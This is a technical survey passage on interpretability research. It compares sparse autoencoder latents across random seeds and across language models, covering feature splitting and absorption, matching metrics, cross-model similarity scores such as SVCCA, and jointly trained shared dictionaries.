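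As a further check, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights produced few latents that recurred, although many of the latents still received plausible descriptions. Recurrence is therefore better evidence that a latent reflects something the network has learned than a plausible description is.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel et al., 2025) makes latents more stable by tying each decoder direction to reference points derived from the data. In images of rabbits, its SAE found separate latents for ears, face, body and paws. Song and colleagues warn that such constraints may reduce what an SAE can represent. A constraint can also produce agreement between SAEs without improving their features. In the extreme case, two SAEs with the same fixed random decoder directions would have a PW-MCC of 1.

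Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents from several runs, removed duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. This helps when comparing models because it makes the latents depend less on the random seed without forcing the two models' latents to agree, though it requires training several SAEs per model.

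### Splitting and absorption

Two SAEs can also divide a feature between latents in different ways. Leask and colleagues (2025) studied feature splitting, in which several specific latents in one SAE replace a more general latent in another. Chanin and colleagues (2024) described feature absorption, which Paulo and Belrose illustrate with an SAE that has one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". The general latent may fail to fire on "lion" because the specific latent covers that word instead.

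The effect of splitting on a correlation is easy to calculate. Suppose a latent in the first SAE is 1 on a share $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest. In the second SAE, two latents each fire on half of those inputs and never together. The covariance between the whole latent and one half is $\tfrac p2(1-p)$, and their variances are $p(1-p)$ and $\tfrac p2(1-\tfrac p2)$, so

$$r=\frac{\tfrac p2(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,\tfrac p2\,(1-\tfrac p2)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{2-p}}$$

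If a second SAE splits a binary latent into two latents that each fire on a different half of its inputs, the correlation between the original and either half is 0.705 for a latent that fires on 1% of inputs. It approaches $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, as the latent becomes rarer. The second SAE has kept the whole feature, but the squared correlation with either half is only about 0.5. The two halves sum exactly to the original latent, so a regression that predicts it from both has an $R^2$ of 1.

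More splitting lowers the correlation further. If a rare latent splits into $n$ equal parts, each part correlates with the original at about $1/\sqrt n$, the same as the correlation between a neuron that mixes $n$ features equally and each of those features. One-to-one matching makes this worse because only one part can be matched to the original latent, and the others must be matched to whatever latents are left.

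Absorption affects the two latents differently. If "lion" accounts for 10% of the inputs on which the L-word latent should fire, missing those inputs lowers its correlation with an intact L-word latent only to about 0.95. The lion latent still fires on the same inputs, so its activations can perfectly match those of a non-absorbing lion latent. But its decoder direction now includes the L-word direction as well as its own. If those two directions are at right angles and equally strong, the decoders of the absorbing and non-absorbing lion latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.71.

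Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason latents depend on the seed. According to research they cite, absorption gets worse with longer training and with fewer active latents, but agreement between seeds improved in both cases. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, though they caution that the available test may not suit SAEs trained on feed-forward layers. This argument doesn't rule out splitting, which may be why SAEs with more latents agree less.

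### Matching by decoder direction or by activation

Comparing decoder directions can therefore give a different result from comparing activations for the same pair of latents. Suppose one half-latent's direction is the original's direction plus a perpendicular context direction half as long, and the other's is the original's direction minus that context direction. Each half has a decoder cosine of 0.89 with the original but an activation correlation of only 0.71.

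| | Decoder directions | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Must be the same for both SAEs | the layer and network | the inputs |
| Works between different networks | no | yes |
| A split latent, as above | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| An absorbing lion latent, as above | 0.71 | nearly 1 |
| Rare latents | no inputs needed for the match | chance correlations can be high |

Both measures can be computed for two SAEs on the same layer, and a latent that matches on both is a safer candidate for a shared feature. Paulo and Belrose's rule, which combines encoder and decoder directions, partly substitutes for this check because the encoder determines when a latent fires. But the encoder's direction alone doesn't capture the threshold or the competition with other latents.

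Requiring unique partners matters less in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues found a 98% overlap between the latents matched by best-partner and one-to-one matching, and Paulo and Belrose also found little difference.

The cosine expected by chance depends on the number of neurons. In a layer with 768 neurons, the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.14 with a given direction, so a threshold of 0.7 is far above chance. In a layer with 64 neurons, however, the best of only 512 random directions would reach about 0.37. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 between SAEs trained on networks that solve physical equations, which would be no evidence of agreement in such a narrow layer.

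Averages and thresholds also emphasize different things. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three numbers: the mean best cosine, the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that also pass a stricter test like Paulo and Belrose's. Reporting all three makes the results easier to compare with other studies.

None of these measures shows whether two latents have the same function in the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes an additional test that removes each latent of a matched pair in turn and compares the effects on the network's output. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Researchers who want to edit a model's behavior should probably use such a test, since a high cosine doesn't guarantee that two latents fire on the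 same inputs.

### Latents in different language models

Researchers compared the neurons of language models before they compared latents. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) looked for universal neurons in copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes their score, they took a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another copy and subtracted its highest correlation after a random rotation of that copy's neurons. They then averaged this difference over four other copies:

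$$\text{excess}_i=\frac14\sum_{m=1}^{4}\Big(\max_j C^{(m)}_{ij}-\max_j \tilde C^{(m)}_{ij}\Big)$$

where $C^{(m)}$ holds the correlations with copy $m$ and $\tilde C^{(m)}$ those with its rotated neurons. This is a version of the rotation test that gives a result for each neuron. It is less suitable for latents, because a rotation turns sparse latents into dense mixtures, which usually correlate less by chance. Shuffled inputs give a fairer baseline.

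Later work matched latents across models by their activations. Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for corresponding latents in transformers and in Mamba, an architecture that processes text through a running internal state instead of attention. Such comparisons are easiest when both models split text into the same tokens, because otherwise the rows of the two response matrices have no obvious pairing.

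In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) first paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then tested whether the paired latents' decoder directions were arranged similarly in both models. For example, if the latents for "king" and "queen" were close together in one model, their matches should be close together in the other. They applied SVCCA and RSA to the two models' decoder weights, using matrices whose rows corresponded to pairs of latents instead of inputs and whose columns were coordinates of each model's residual stream.

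For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same latents. RSA gave only 0.20, compared with almost 0 for random pairings. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layers were never significantly similar.

### Does pairing first inflate the second score?

The latents are paired by their activations, but SVCCA compares their weights, so the pairing doesn't guarantee a high score. Bad pairs should lower the score, and there were probably many of them, because the Gemma comparisons used only 22,500 tokens and rare latents easily correlate by chance in such a small sample. Lan and colleagues found that a set of pairs with a moderately high mean correlation, such as 0.6, could have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

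The bigger problem is that the 0.70 score covers only a selected part of each SAE. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs that shared a partner. This left 10% to 30% of the pairs, typically about 20%. They report that removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores significantly. A reader therefore needs to know the share of latents kept as well as the score. In a comparison of two Llama models, they kept only 7% of the pairs, and the score was 0.30.

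Random pairing is also a weak baseline. Suppose half the latents in each model concern numbers and half concern names, and the two groups point in different directions. If we paired number latents with number latents and name latents with name latents, but otherwise at random, the decoder weights would still share one strong direction, and the score could easily beat that of fully random pairs. This would show that both models separate numbers from names, but not that any individual latents correspond.

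A fairer baseline would shuffle the pairs only within a group. Lan and colleagues did this for several kinds of concept, with these SVCCA scores for one pair of layers in each pair of models:

| Concept | Pythia-70m and 160m | Shuffled within concept | Gemma-1-2B and 2-2B | Shuffled within concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
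| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All the scores were significant except the Gemma score for countries. These results are more convincing than the 0.70, because knowing a latent's general topic isn't enough to produce them, though a concept could still contain smaller groups, such as months and weekdays. The shuffled scores are higher for countries and emotions, probably because those concepts had only 21 to 35 pairs each, compared with more than 100 for the calendar.

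The shuffles give only a lower reference point. An upper one would be the same score, with the same filters, for two SAEs trained on one model from different seeds. Public SAEs may not be suitable for this. The developers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every SAE. Two SAEs from this collection could therefore agree more than independently initialized ones would.

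### One dictionary for several models

Joint training avoids the need for matching because the models share one set of latents. A crosscoder learns latents for several models or layers at once, and each latent has a separate decoder direction for each model or layer. Researchers often use crosscoders to find differences between a model and its fine-tuned version. The universal SAEs of Thasarathan and colleagues encode one randomly chosen model's activations for each batch of inputs, then use the resulting latents to reconstruct every model's activations.

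*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a shared dictionary of 32,768 latents on four language models from different families, with about a billion parameters each. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first cut each text into the shortest stretches that began and ended at a token boundary in all four. Each model had its own encoder and decoder. Half of the training steps used all four models together to choose the active latents, and the other half used one model to choose them for all four. Each model's code also had to reconstruct the other models' activity.

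How the active latents are chosen greatly affects the result. The table shows the median correlation between two models' activations of the same latent. For separate SAEs, it shows each latent's correlation with its best partner.

| Method | Models choose together | Each model chooses alone |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC, an earlier joint method | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Universal SAE | not applicable | 0.00 |
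| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | not applicable | 0.43 |

When latents are selected jointly for all the models, each latent is available to all of them or to none, which automatically raises the correlation. The second column is therefore the better test, and it shows that joint training doesn't guarantee that a latent works the same way in every model.

As with other jointly trained latents, the 0.79 is partly a result of the joint training. In a smaller experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement that each code reconstruct the other models, and the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. A useful control would train the same kind of dictionary on one trained and one untrained model. Any correlation there would come from the shared text, the architecture and the dictionary's training method rather than from anything both models had learned.

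Joint dictionaries are more persuasive as tools. Ognev and colleagues could attach a new model by training only its encoder and decoder, and many descriptions written for a latent in one model also fitted it in the others. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead maps all models into a common space and then trains a single SAE there. For the same input, two models' sets of 32 active latents had a Jaccard overlap (shared latents divided by all latents in either set) of about 0.6, so they shared about 24. The overlap was equally high for a model left out of the SAE's training.

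Similar descriptions don't mean that the models use a latent in the same way. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each latent affects a model's output, and these scores correlated at only 0.48 between models. They concluded that the latents' functions are only partly aligned.

### What remains after the seed control

Ognev and colleagues also measured the ceiling for separately trained SAEs. They gave each latent its best partner by activation correlation and took the median:

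| Comparison | Median best correlation |
|---|---|
| Two SAEs on Qwen3, different seeds | 0.77 |
| SAEs on two different models | 0.45 |
| Residual-stream coordinates of two different models | 0.14 |

The correlation of 0.45 between models may understate how much they share, because even two SAEs on the same model reach only 0.77. If we treat the SAEs' disagreement as measurement noise, the standard correction divides 0.45 by 0.77 and gives 0.58. This is a rough estimate, because the correction isn't designed for best-partner correlations and assumes that SAEs on the other models are equally reliable.

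The gap between 0.45 and 0.77 suggests that the models' latents differ for reasons other than the seed. The medians for the six pairs of models ranged from 0.40 to 0.51, all well below the ceiling of 0.77. However, that ceiling comes from one pair of seeds on one model. Comparing two copies of one model trained from different seeds would show how much of the gap comes from the models' families and how much would appear between any two training runs.

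The finding that latents match across models better than neurons do also looks sound, since 0.45 is well above 0.14. Repeating the comparison with shuffled inputs would show how much of the difference comes from chance correlations between sparse latents. For the image classifiers of Longon and colleagues, matching SAEs trained with different seeds on the same classifier would provide a ceiling, showing how much of the remaining mismatch is due to the SAEs.

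Lan and colleagues' evidence that latents are arranged similarly across models holds up against shuffled controls within most concepts, but it covers only the minority of latents they could pair. Claims that a feature is missing from a model are much weaker, because a latent can lack a match even among SAEs trained on the same network. About a third of the latents in one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were missing from eight others trained on that network. Before claiming that a feature is missing, a researcher should check that the latent recurs across several seeds in its own model, and that neither a group of the other model's latents nor a regression on its neurons can reproduce it.
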